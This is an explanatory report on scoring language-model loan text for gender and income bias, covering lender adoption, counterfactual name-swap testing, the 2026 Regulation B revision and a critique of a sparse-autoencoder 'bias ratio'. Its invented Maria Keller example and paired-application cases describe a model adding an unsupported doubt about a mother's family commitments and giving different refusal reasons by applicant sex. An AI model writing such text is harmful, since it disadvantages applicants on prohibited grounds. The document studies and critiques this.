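# Measuring gender and income bias in text that language models generate for lending decisions

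## What loan text do language models write, and what does it mean to score it for bias?

Language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Banks and other lenders have begun to use them for loan paperwork, and researchers have proposed ways to score such text for bias, including bias about an applicant's gender or income. A bias score is any number meant to measure how biased a text, or a set of texts, is. Some scores are based on word counts, and others on numbers inside the model. The meaning of a score depends on which text it describes and how its designers defined bias.

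Lending involves several kinds of writing. Lenders first send out adverts and emails that tell people which loans are meant for them. Before a decision, the underwriter (the person who judges whether the applicant is likely to repay) wants a recommendation with a rationale. For a business loan, this is usually a credit memo, which sets out the borrower's finances and the case for or against lending. Staff also add notes to the file, about a phone call or a missing payslip. If the lender refuses the loan, it gives reasons, which American mortgage lenders record as standard categories called reason codes. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine codes that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, refusal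 of mortgage insurance, and "other". The lender then writes the applicant a letter that puts the codes into sentences.

An applicant sees the letter and the advert but rarely the memo or the file note, so a remark there about her family can influence the loan officer without her having a chance to dispute it.

### What lenders use the models for

Surveys show wide use of AI in finance, but they seldom report separately on language models that write about applicants. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms, as well as AI vendors and regulators. Of the firms that answered, 54% were at least piloting AI in credit risk and underwriting, and 64% in marketing. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, including statistical models that produce no text. Separately, 71% of firms were adopting generative AI,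 which produces text or images, but this figure covers its use for any purpose. The share of lenders that use language models to write loan memos can't be calculated from these figures. Most uses were also still in pilot or development, and more than half of the firms were fintech companies.

The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 55% of surveyed banks already use general-purpose AI or AI agents in consumer-facing processes, and it lists drafting legal, support and marketing documents among the relevant uses. The evidence on credit memos comes mostly from consultants. A 2025 survey by McKinsey and IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers, found that institutions were prioritising underwriting support, including memo drafting. In commercial banking, according to McKinsey's *Embracing generative AI in credit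 risk*, the model extracts and analyses financial information and drafts sections of the memo from preset instructions, and a portfolio manager reviews the draft. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports that progress has been slower than most banks expected and that only a few institutions, mainly larger ones, are ahead.

The research firm Celent polled 106 consumer lenders in the United States in August 2025. Two-thirds had carried out a generative AI strategy or would do so by 2026, according to The Credit Union Connection, a trade outlet. Zest AI, which sells lending software, paid for the survey, and a lender with a strategy may not have a working system. Crosman (2026), in *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event*, described the examples that American lenders presented at an industry event last spring as "more practical than transformational".

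The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. None reported using generative AI to score credit, and the banks gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as their reasons (ECB, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) explains that they mainly use models built from decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of splits on their data, but warns that the sample is too small to show much about the whole sector. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), by the Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann, likewise says that language models "are not standard as standalone credit risk models" and typically do worse than established methods on tables of figures. Tripathy and Buckmann expect a hybrid, in which a language model extracts facts from documents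 and a conventional model uses them to score the applicant. A slanted summary could then affect the decision even though the language model didn't make it.

Human review offers less protection than it might seem to. At the ECB's 13 banks, AI generally supported human decisions, though banks sometimes automated small retail loans. But the banks interpreted "human in the loop" differently, and at some it meant only explaining the decision to customers who asked. That explanation comes after the decision, and even if it sounds fair, it shows little about how the decision was made.

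### Text in, text out, and the decision

An invented example illustrates what can be scored for bias. A lender gives a language model a mortgage application from Maria Keller, who runs a small catering business. She earned $58,000 last year and wants to borrow $230,000. Her monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would be 43% of her income. The model also receives a note from the loan officer, which says that she cut her hours after the birth of her second child and expects to be back at full capacity by autumn.

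The model writes: "Recommend refusal. The debt-to-income ratio is high and recent income has been unstable. The applicant's family commitments make a return to full earnings uncertain." It assigns the codes for debt-to-income ratio and employment history. It also drafts a polite letter telling Ms Keller that her obligations are too large for her income. The officer reads the recommendation, agrees, and refuses the loan.

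If someone scores the input text, words such as "birth" and "child" will raise the count of gendered words. But the officer used those words to record a fact before the model had written anything, so a high score describes the file rather than the model's output.

The note gave a date for Ms Keller's return to full work. In the recommendation, the model replaced that date with a sentence about family commitments, raising a doubt that was not in the note. The letter omits this doubt, so an auditor who scored only letters would find nothing wrong with this case, while one who scored recommendations might.

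The decision is a yes or a no, so it contains no words to score. It may well be correct, since many lenders would hesitate at 43% whoever the applicant was. Finding out whether gender played a part requires knowing what the decision would have been if a man had submitted the same application.

### Difference and unfairness

Researchers use "bias" in two senses, and much of the confusion about bias scores comes from mixing them up. One is a systematic difference, meaning that the output shifts in a consistent direction when some attribute of the applicant changes. The other is unfairness, meaning a difference or a remark that wrongs somebody. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) state in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that they measure only the systematic shift, and that whether a shift is inappropriate depends on the context and may need a further audit.

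One of their experiments illustrates this distinction. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications, each in two versions that differed by a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The statistics establish that this is a bias in the descriptive sense. Calling it unfair also requires the premise that religion should play no part in a loan decision, which nearly everyone accepts but the experiment does not establish.

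It is much harder to show that a systematic difference in a model's decisions is unjustified when the difference is by income rather than gender, because income bears on whether a person can repay. A model that refuses poorer applicants more often may be doing exactly what a lender needs. A statement that $58,000 will not cover the payments is an assessment of the loan, whereas a statement that people on such incomes tend to be careless with money is a stereotype. Both mention low income in a negative context, so a score based on the topic will not distinguish them.

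Generated text can be unfair even when no difference between groups is measured. If a letter to a woman includes the claim that mothers seldom keep up their payments, it wrongs her regardless of what other letters contain. Whether it also breaks the law depends on the prohibited bases, the characteristics such as sex or marital status on which a lender may not discriminate. A model that described all applicants with modest incomes in the same contemptuous tone would also be unfair, but it would pass a test for gender differences.

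### One text, or two sets of texts

A bias score can rate a single text or compare two sets of texts. A lender that wants to stop a biased letter before it goes out needs a score for that letter alone. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats women differently from men needs to measure the gap between two sets. In their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) divide existing metrics in this way and argue that comparisons capture the effect of hidden bias on behaviour better than single values do.

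In one example, a model is given separate prompts for reference letters about Kelly, a 22-year-old female student, and Joseph, a male student of the same age at the same university. Kelly's letter praises her interpersonal skills and teamwork, while Joseph's praises his leadership and calls him a role model for his peers. Both letters are warm, and neither contains a phrase that a reviewer would strike out, so the difference is apparent only when the two are compared. Even then, two letters are weak evidence of bias, because the model may word the same letter differently if prompted again. Showing bias requires many such pairs of letters that differ in the same direction.

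Letters about Kelly and Joseph form a counterfactual pair: two versions of one request, or of one loan application, that differ only in a group signal such as a name or a pronoun. For lending, the file might shrink to a single line:

- Maria Keller, self-employed caterer, income $58,000, loan $230,000, debt-to-income ratio 43%.
- Martin Keller, self-employed caterer, income $58,000, loan $230,000, debt-to-income ratio 43%.

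Suppose the model refuses both applicants. It writes that Maria's income "is irregular and may not support repayment", and that Martin's "varies with the season but the business is established". The model gives different reasons for the same decision, and neither reason contains a gendered word. Because only the name changed, the difference can't be due to the applicants' finances, but it could still be due to chance.

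Researchers build many pairs to rule out chance. Tripathy and Buckmann made 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with the same credit score, income, loan amount and location within each pair and only the name changed. The names signalled race, with 15 common among Black Americans and 15 among White Americans, so the study gives evidence about race but only a method for studying gender. They also compared names within the same racial group, as a placebo. The same check would work for the Kellers. If replacing Maria with Laura changes the text as much as replacing Maria with Martin, the model is reacting to the change of name and not to gender.

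When the outcome is a decision, the pairs that matter are those in which one applicant is approved and the other rejected. Suppose this happens in 40 of 1,000 pairs. If the woman is rejected in 30 and the man in 10, women's approval rate is two percentage points lower than men's. If each is rejected in 20, the rates are equal and the standard test detects no systematic bias, even though the first name changed the decision in all 40 pairs.

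Results can also depend on how the text signals the applicant's group. In a hiring task, Arcuschin and colleagues marked gender by pronouns, first names ("Neil" became "Neila") or an explicit label such as "male Director", and the same model could show a significant shift with one method and none with another. Agarwal and colleagues, who tested for racial bias, used neighbourhoods instead of names. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused and presented each one with the details of two neighbourhoods, one with a large minority population and one mostly White. These pairs are slightly less closely matched than the Kellers because the neighbourhood's relative income also changed, though the researchers kept it within a 10% tolerance.

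Income is harder to test with paired applications than gender, because halving an applicant's income also changes the debt-to-income ratio. An experimenter could shrink the loan and the debts in proportion to preserve the ratio, but a household with less money left at the end of the month is still a somewhat riskier borrower. A pair can also miss a burden that falls mainly on one group. If the model marks down anyone who took time off for a child, it treats Maria and Martin equally in the test, but among real applicants it would mark down more women than men.

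### The families of score

Studies in this area commonly use four kinds of score. A lexicon score counts the terms in a text that appear on a fixed word list, sometimes giving each term a weight. A word ratio compares how often a word appears in texts about one group with how often it appears in texts about another, so it cannot score a single text. A trained classifier is a second model that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a new text is to be biased. Activation scores use the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a text. One example is the bias ratio, which is the share of the model's active internal features that have a bias-related label.

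Many lenders lack the access needed to compute internal scores. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms ran workflows on foundation models from outside suppliers, most commonly OpenAI, and companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not usually let customers inspect its activations. Tripathy and Buckmann used models whose weights anyone can download. Internal scores are also hard to interpret, because a model's activations respond to what it reads as well as to what it writes. A high score on Ms Keller's file could come from the doubt about her family commitments or simply from the officer's note that she had a second child.

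## When is a remark about an applicant's sex or income discriminatory?

American law treats the loan officer's note about Ms Keller's reduced hours differently from the model's doubt about her return to full earnings. The note records a change in her income, which a lender may consider. The model's sentence comes close to assuming that a category of people will bear or raise children and therefore earn less, which Regulation B, the federal rules on credit discrimination, forbids. A score that rates both remarks alike because they mention family doesn't separate the lawful remark from the suspect one.

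### What the law protects

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added grounds including race, religion, age and income from public assistance. The current wording, in the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", which is broad enough to include memos and file notes as well as the final decision.

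The level of an applicant's income is not a prohibited basis, so a lender may refuse someone who earns too little to make the payments. The source of income is a prohibited basis only when it is public assistance. Suppose two applicants each receive $2,000 a month, one in wages and the other in Social Security disability payments, and both incomes should last as long as the loan. The lender can't refuse the second applicant on the grounds that the money comes from the government. Regulation B also stops lenders from discounting income merely because it comes from part-time work or a pension, though they may consider its amount and how long it will probably last.

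Under the U.S. Code, lenders may ask about some protected matters. A lender may ask whether income comes from public assistance to judge the income's amount and "probable continuance", and may ask about marital status to establish its rights if the borrower doesn't pay. Words such as "married" and "benefits" can therefore appear in a file for lawful reasons.

A remark in an applicant's file matters mainly as evidence of why the lender decided as it did. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, published a major revision of it on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. A footnote in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) cites a 1997 employment case, *Venters v. City of Delphi*. The appeals court held that remarks showing a decision-maker's tendency to judge people by illegal criteria can be direct evidence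 of discrimination, even if they fall short of an admission. This is harder to apply to a memo written by a model, because the officer who signs it may not share, or even have noticed, the reasoning in it.

### Statements that discourage applicants

Read literally, the Act protects only people who apply for credit. The CFPB gives the example of a sign outside a lender's office that offers credit only to applicants under 65. If someone reads the sign and leaves without applying, the lender has arguably not broken the Act. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the rules at the time, closed this loophole in 1975 by banning statements that discourage people from applying.

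Until July 2026, the test was whether a statement would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from making or pursuing an application. A narrower test now requires that the lender directed the statement at applicants or prospective applicants and knew, or had reason to know, that it would lead a reasonable person to expect refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. The test covers only words and images. The official commentary used to extend the ban to "acts or practices", and regulators had applied it to decisions about where to open branches or advertise, but the CFPB deleted that phrase.

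Under the new commentary, lenders still may not tell a retired applicant not to bother applying, or use interview scripts that discourage people on a prohibited basis. Another example in the commentary used to cover advertising that would "express, imply, or suggest" a discriminatory preference, but now covers only public statements that "express" one. A language model asked to advertise a small-business loan might describe a father expanding his workshop while his wife looks after the home, which implies a preference for men without excluding anyone. Consumer groups objected that discouragement often works by implication, and one commenter cited a 1991 Senate report that treated advertising implying a preference as prohibited. The CFPB denied that only the most overt statements remain unlawful, but a lender could defend the workshop advert more easily under the new wording.

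Targeted marketing has also become easier to defend. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging people who were not the intended recipients. A lender can therefore email men urging them to apply, and this does not legally count as discouraging the women who never received the message. Opponents warned that lenders could post signs such as "Whites encouraged to apply". The CFPB answered that the rule does not permit signs that express a discriminatory preference. An email campaign is harder to judge because each email contains only encouragement, while the mailing list determines who is excluded.

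A statement can satisfy the discouragement rule and still form part of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a prohibited basis. Under the commentary, lenders may advise people to seek out financial education. If a model gave that advice to women but not to men with similar finances, no single reply would violate the discouragement rule, but the pattern could be evidence of disparate treatment.

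### The duty to give specific reasons

The other rule about language applies after a refusal. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, and under the U.S. Code the statement must contain the "specific reasons". The CFPB's official interpretation requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but doesn't specify how many. The 2026 revision did not change these requirements.

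A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific, but they don't have to be detailed. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that a lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying credit score. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant had moved too recently. According to the CFPB, a lender also can't cite an "incomplete application" if it had enough information to decide and refused for another reason. Of the nine reason codes for mortgages, "other" would need more explanation before a lender could use it in a letter.

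This duty requires the stated reasons to be accurate, whatever their tone. The lender told Ms Keller in its letter that her obligations were too large for her income. If the doubt about her family was also a principal reason for the refusal, the letter was deficient for omitting it, even though nothing in its wording would offend a reader. Including the doubt would have made the letter more accurate and also given her evidence of discrimination. A low bias score for a refusal letter is therefore poor evidence that the lender complied with the law.

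### The dispute over disparate impact

Disparate impact means that a neutral practice, such as marking down everyone who took time off for a child, harms one group more than another. Until July 2026, under the commentary to Regulation B, such a practice could be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Regulation B now states that this "effects test" does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A neutral criterion that acts as a proxy for group membership is still unlawful, but only if the lender designed or applied it with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging a group.

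The word "intention" is hard to apply to lenders that use language models, because a lender may not know that its model penalises career breaks. Under the new wording, that ignorance could protect the lender. Many commenters told the CFPB that intent is particularly hard to prove when an AI model makes the assessment. The CFPB replied that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain unlawful. It also said that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and so hold back models that expand access to credit, and that any remaining gap is "a choice of Congress".

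The CFPB argued mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex and other characteristics. It reads that phrase as a reference to motive. The Supreme Court has recognized disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, as the Fair Housing Act does with the words "otherwise make unavailable". When the Federal Reserve Board added the effects test to Regulation B in 1977, it relied on congressional committee reports, not on the statute's wording. The CFPB also argued that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to consider race and sex when designing policies, contrary to the purpose of the Act and possibly to the Constitution.

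Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same words. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the Act and left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices.

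The hardest precedent for the CFPB is a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on the Fair Housing Act. The Court held that a section banning discrimination in home loans "because of" race, sex and other characteristics also covers disparate impact, though the section doesn't mention effects. The CFPB responds that this section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination, and that the exemptions in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act all make sense without disparate impact.

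The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims under the Act, with little analysis, and two have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them. In the American Banker article *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, Elena Grigera Babinecz, a former CFPB fair-lending official, said she thought the agency had a strong argument before the current Supreme Court, which looks first to a statute's language.

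Two lawsuits challenge the revision. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court in Washington in May 2026, alleging that the CFPB exceeded its authority, analysed costs and benefits inadequately and failed to answer comments. It did not ask the court to suspend the changes in the meantime. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second suit, in Massachusetts, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The NCLC is helping to represent the plaintiffs, so its legal analysis comes from a participant in the dispute. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the new case as widening an ongoing legal battle, so the revision's legality was still unsettled at the end of October.

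### What other laws still cover

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but the NCLC notes that they rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. The Act's protected characteristics include sex and familial status, which covers having children in the household, but not marital status or income from public assistance. Because Ms Keller applied for a mortgage, she could use the Act to challenge a rule against career breaks.

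An applicant for a car loan would have to rely on state law, or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts need not defer to that reading. Every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, though not all cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator considers disparate impact covered by its state's law, and reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its revision. American Banker expects many lenders to keep their compliance programmes, because claims can reach back five years and a later administration could revive them.

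Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep analysing how their policies affect different groups. It declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the other laws involved. The CFPB has therefore not explicitly assured lenders that they may compare their generated text by applicants' sex.

European Union law retains disparate impact, which it calls indirect discrimination. A 2004 directive bans direct and indirect sex discrimination in access to goods and services, including loans, but exempts the content of advertising. For most consumer credit other than mortgages, national rules under a 2023 directive apply from 20 November 2026. They forbid discriminatory conditions for granting credit on the grounds in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter names sex, social origin and property, but not marital status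 or receipt of benefits. Under these rules, consumers can also demand human intervention and an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk and phases in the resulting duties. Whether a model that only drafts letters counts as high-risk depends on its role in the assessment.

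### Four sentences from a loan file

A valid score for discrimination would have to detect which fact supports the judgement about the loan, not just which facts the text mentions. Four short sentences illustrate what this requires.

The remark "Income is too low for this loan" is based on the level of income, not on sex, marital status or income source, so it should count as harmless when a text is scored on its own. A lender could still discriminate by writing it about Maria Keller but not about Martin Keller when their figures are identical, and only a comparison would reveal that. If a minimum income excludes more women than men, the evidence is in the lender's approval rates, not in its wording.

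"Income comes from benefits" mentions the source of income but doesn't show whether the lender is holding that source against the applicant. The benefits might come from a private insurer, which would mean they aren't public assistance. If they come from the state, whether the remark is discriminatory depends on the sentence that follows. "The payments end in March and the loan runs for five years" is about how long the income will last, which a lender may consider, whereas "People on benefits are unreliable borrowers" treats the source itself as a defect. Scoring the remark requires reading both sentences together and knowing what kind of benefits the applicant receives.

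If a loan officer describes an applicant as a "single mother with irregular income", the irregular income is a legitimate concern because it affects whether she can make each payment. "Single" states her marital status, and "mother" states her sex and that she has a child. A lender may consider the cost of supporting a child if it does so for all applicants, but it can record the number of dependants without calling anyone a single mother. The officer may have used the phrase only as a description, so it does not prove discrimination. If it were the stated ground for a refusal, it would suggest that sex or marital status contributed to the decision.

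An auditor could test which details affect the assessment by changing one at a time. If the assessment improves when "mother" becomes "father", the applicant's sex affects it. If it improves when "single" becomes "married", the cause may be marital status itself or the second income a spouse might bring in, so both versions should state the same household income. If neither change makes a difference and the assessment improves only when the income becomes regular, the model is probably responding to the regularity of income, which is a legitimate factor.

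"Women default more often" relies on sex alone, and showing that it was statistically true would be no defence. The CFPB's commentary allows age as a variable in a statistically sound credit scoring system, subject to conditions, but no other prohibited basis. If the sentence appeared in a recommendation to refuse a woman's application, it would be strong evidence of disparate treatment. In an advert, it could lead a reasonable woman to expect a refusal or a higher rate, which is the current test for discouragement. But an economist might write the same sentence in a study of past loans, and a training manual might quote it as an example of what staff must not write. A score based only on the words would rate all four uses the same.

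## How does the bias ratio tell flagged loan text from approved text?

To compute the bias ratio, researchers first identify the internal features of a language model that are highly active on biased sentences. The ratio is the share of another text's active features that belong to that group. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, computed it for five invented sentences about loans. A bias filter flagged three of them for review, with ratios between 0.364 and 0.405. It approved the other two, with ratios of 0.250 and 0.283, where "approved" means only that the filter let them through.

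Both authors are quantitative analysts at Barclays, writing in a personal capacity. Most of their paper demonstrates other ways of inspecting language models used in finance, and the bias experiment takes up about a page. The experiment still deserves close examination because an internal score could in principle detect bias that a word count would miss. If a model had a feature that became active whenever a text treated women as bad risks, a score based on that feature would detect the idea in any wording.

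### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Each layer of the model updates the list. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. On the usual account, the model represents far more concepts than it has numbers in the list, so concepts must share numbers, and one number can rise for several unrelated topics.

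A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will match one concept. In another experiment in their paper, Tatsat and Shater used a dictionary of 16,384 features, about seven for every number in the list.

The encoder takes the list of activations, x, and computes one value for each feature. It forms a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

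h = ReLU(Ex + b)

E holds the weights, b holds the constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A feature is active if its value in h is above zero.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the active features:

x′ = Dh

Each column of D is one feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results.

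Training adjusts E, b and D to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of all the feature activations, multiplied by a constant α that sets how heavily training penalises activity.

To see what the penalty does, suppose the list has only two numbers, x = (2.0, 1.5), and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The decoder can rebuild x exactly by using either (1, 0) at strength 2.0 and (0, 1) at strength 1.5, or (0.8, 0.6) alone at strength 2.5. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.35 for the two-feature version and 0.25 for the one-feature version, so training pushes towards the single feature.

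Tatsat and Shater describe this basic design, but the autoencoders they name, Google's Gemma Scope, use a variant called JumpReLU. JumpReLU learns a separate cutoff for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero. The cutoffs directly affect the bias ratio because they determine which features count as active.

The loss rewards accurate and economical reconstruction, and nothing in it refers to prejudice or any other human concept. Afterwards, another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and labels the feature with a short description of what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts these labels. When Tatsat and Shater searched it for "gender bias awareness", they found one feature labelled as concerning gender differences and discrimination, and another labelled "instances of discussions on bias, privilege, and accountability in social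 contexts". Both labels describe text about bias, so a bank's equal-opportunity policy would fit them at least as well as a prejudiced remark.

### From invented sentences to a ratio

To choose the features for their filter, Tatsat and Shater wrote a few sentences that expressed bias about gender, marital status or ethnicity in lending. They ran these through the model and treated features with consistently high activation as bias-related. They do not name the model or the layer for this experiment, say how many features they chose, or list the labels. They also do not mention comparing the biased sentences with neutral sentences about similar loans.

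Without that comparison, the list could include features that respond to any loan text. A similar problem arose in the paper's hallucination experiment, where Tatsat and Shater ranked features by their activation on financial material. The top fifteen included features for cholesterol-lowering drugs, online forums and the marker at the start of a text. They then reviewed the labels in that experiment and based the final measure on two features. They report no such review for the bias features.

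The bias ratio is defined as the percentage of activated features that are bias-related. Read literally, this is a count of features. The hallucination experiment, however, used the summed activations of the chosen features divided by the total activation. The two methods can give very different results. If two of ten active features are bias-related, with activations of 6 and 4 out of a total of 20, the count gives 0.2 and the weighted version gives 0.5.

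The bias ratio probably isn't a simple count of features over the sentence, because one published score is 0.283334, and no fraction with a denominator below 10,000 produces that number. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) report about 158 active features per token for the Gemma Scope autoencoders they used in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*. At that rate, an eleven-word sentence would activate at most about 2,000 different features, too few for such a denominator. Tatsat and Shater may have weighted the features by activation, or averaged a separate ratio for each token. Another team would have to guess which, and could get different scores for the same sentences.

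The filter flags a text when the activation of the chosen features exceeds a preset threshold. Tatsat and Shater don't report the threshold's value or specify whether it applies to the bias ratio or to the activations themselves. Any cutoff on the ratio between about 0.29 and 0.36 would sort the five sentences the same way. For the hallucination experiment, they used a threshold of 20%, chosen for illustration, which would flag all five sentences if applied to the bias ratio.

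### What five scores can show

| Sentence | Bias ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan." | 0.405 | Flagged |
| "Male applicants in this age group are more responsible with repayments compared to females." | 0.395 | Flagged |
| "Loan denied due to high default rates among female entrepreneurs." | 0.364 | Flagged |
| "Applicant has a stable job and good credit score, approval recommended." | 0.283 | Approved |
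| "Application assessed based on income, and debt-to-income ratio." | 0.250 | Approved |

The flagged sentences have an average bias ratio of 0.388, and the approved ones average 0.267. The smallest gap between the two groups is 0.081, between the sentence about female entrepreneurs and the one about a stable job.

If the filter flags whatever scores above a cutoff, flagged text will always score higher than approved text, no matter what the score measures. It is more informative that the three sentences most readers would call biased all scored above the two that most would call neutral. But a score unrelated to bias would produce this ranking one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick the bottom two sentences out of five and only one of them picks both neutral sentences. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, a standard no score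 could meet with only three biased and two neutral sentences. With five of each, chance would produce a perfect ranking only one time in 252.

Even the figure of one in ten assumes that Tatsat and Shater chose the features without using these five sentences. They don't say whether they used them, but two of the flagged sentences contain phrases that they also give as examples of language that would trigger the filter. If they did choose the features using these sentences, the test is circular, because features chosen for being highly active on the sentence about the single mother will be highly active on it again. With thousands of features available, the same procedure could probably separate two groups of sentences this small even if neither had anything to do with bias.

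The neutral sentences also score surprisingly high. By the paper's definition, about a quarter of the active features in "Application assessed based on income, and debt-to-income ratio" are bias-related, although the sentence mentions no group of people. On average, the flagged sentences score only about 1.5 times as high as the approved ones. If the list does include general loan features, they would raise every score without helping to identify bias.

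The bias ratio can't be a probability in the ordinary sense, although Tatsat and Shater write that it indicates the likelihood of biased language. If it were, the sentence about the single mother would have a 40% chance of being biased, so the filter would have flagged a sentence that was probably fine. The sentence about the debt-to-income ratio would have a 25% chance. If the ratio were calibrated, about 40% of the texts that score 0.4 would be biased. Checking this requires a large collection of texts that people have already judged. The experiment doesn't include this check, so at best the ratio ranks texts from less to more suspect.

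The ratio is also harder to use on a credit memo, which is much longer than one sentence. Suppose a memo contains 39 neutral sentences that score 0.25 and one that scores 0.405, and all 40 count equally. The whole memo scores 0.254, which is lower than the approved sentence about the stable job. A lender could avoid this by scoring each sentence separately, but would then need to know how often neutral sentences cross the threshold.

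Tatsat and Shater call the sentences hypothetical and "purely for representational purposes", and they describe the techniques as potential applications that financial firms have not widely adopted. They also name the lack of benchmarks as an obstacle to evaluating such methods. But they say that higher ratios suggest more significant bias and that the filter reduces the risk of discriminatory decisions. The experiment doesn't measure decisions, so it can't support the claim about risk. It also only scores text and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, although the paper's title mentions reducing bias as well as detecting it.

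Tatsat and Shater also suggest that high activation on the biased sentences may indicate biased representations in the model. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the text is biased. A person needs some concept of sexism to recognise a sexist remark, and a model that registers such a remark may likewise have active features for sexism without sharing the prejudice. Tatsat and Shater wrote the sentences themselves, so the scores describe how a model processes human text, not what it would write about an applicant.

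### Topic or prejudice?

Every flagged sentence mentions sex, using the word "mother", "female", "male" or "females", and neither approved sentence does. Searching for those four words would sort all five sentences correctly. The bias ratio may therefore detect whether a text is about men or women, not whether it says anything unfair about them.

Two of the flagged sentences also contain an adverse judgement about a loan ("high-risk" and "denied"), while none of the approved ones do. A score that measured negative wording would also rank those two above the approved sentences, but negative wording would less easily explain the high score for the comparison of men and women.

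The experiment provides almost no evidence about income bias. Tatsat and Shater attribute the flags to language tied to "gender or income factors", but only one flagged sentence mentions income, and it also mentions a single mother. The approved sentence with the lowest score mentions income too. If "irregular income" did raise the score, the filter would be penalising a legitimate reason for a lending decision.

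Studies of autoencoder features in other settings make the topic explanation more plausible. Tumurchuluun and colleagues tried to separate stereotypes from topics. They gave models short scenarios followed by a question, such as who was uncomfortable with the phone when a grandfather and his grandson tried to book a cab. They compared each feature's activation on the stereotyped answer, "grandfather", with its activation on the alternative, "grandson", and kept the features with the largest differences. Because the scenario was the same in both cases, this should have excluded features for phones or cabs.

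Even so, most of the remaining features described social categories. Of the 139 features with labels in Llama-3.1-8B, 123 matched the category used to select them. The gender features concerned pronouns, words such as "women" and "men", and family roles such as "mother" and "father". Only eight of the 139 came from scenarios about socioeconomic status, so there is much less evidence on income than on gender. Those eight mainly concerned terms such as "working" or "upper" class.

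Tumurchuluun and colleagues also switched features off one at a time and measured the model's bias on a separate benchmark. For the same set of autoencoders, measured bias fell in 62.5% of cases. It rose in others, which suggests that some features had supported answers that went against the stereotype. An active feature on a "bias" list could therefore reduce bias.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for features in Gemma-2 models that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or White. The most predictive feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. This is useful evidence of a prejudiced association inside the model, but it also means that high activation doesn't show whether a note mentions a patient's race or drug use. A feature that combined "mother" with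 "unreliable income" would create the same problem in a loan file.

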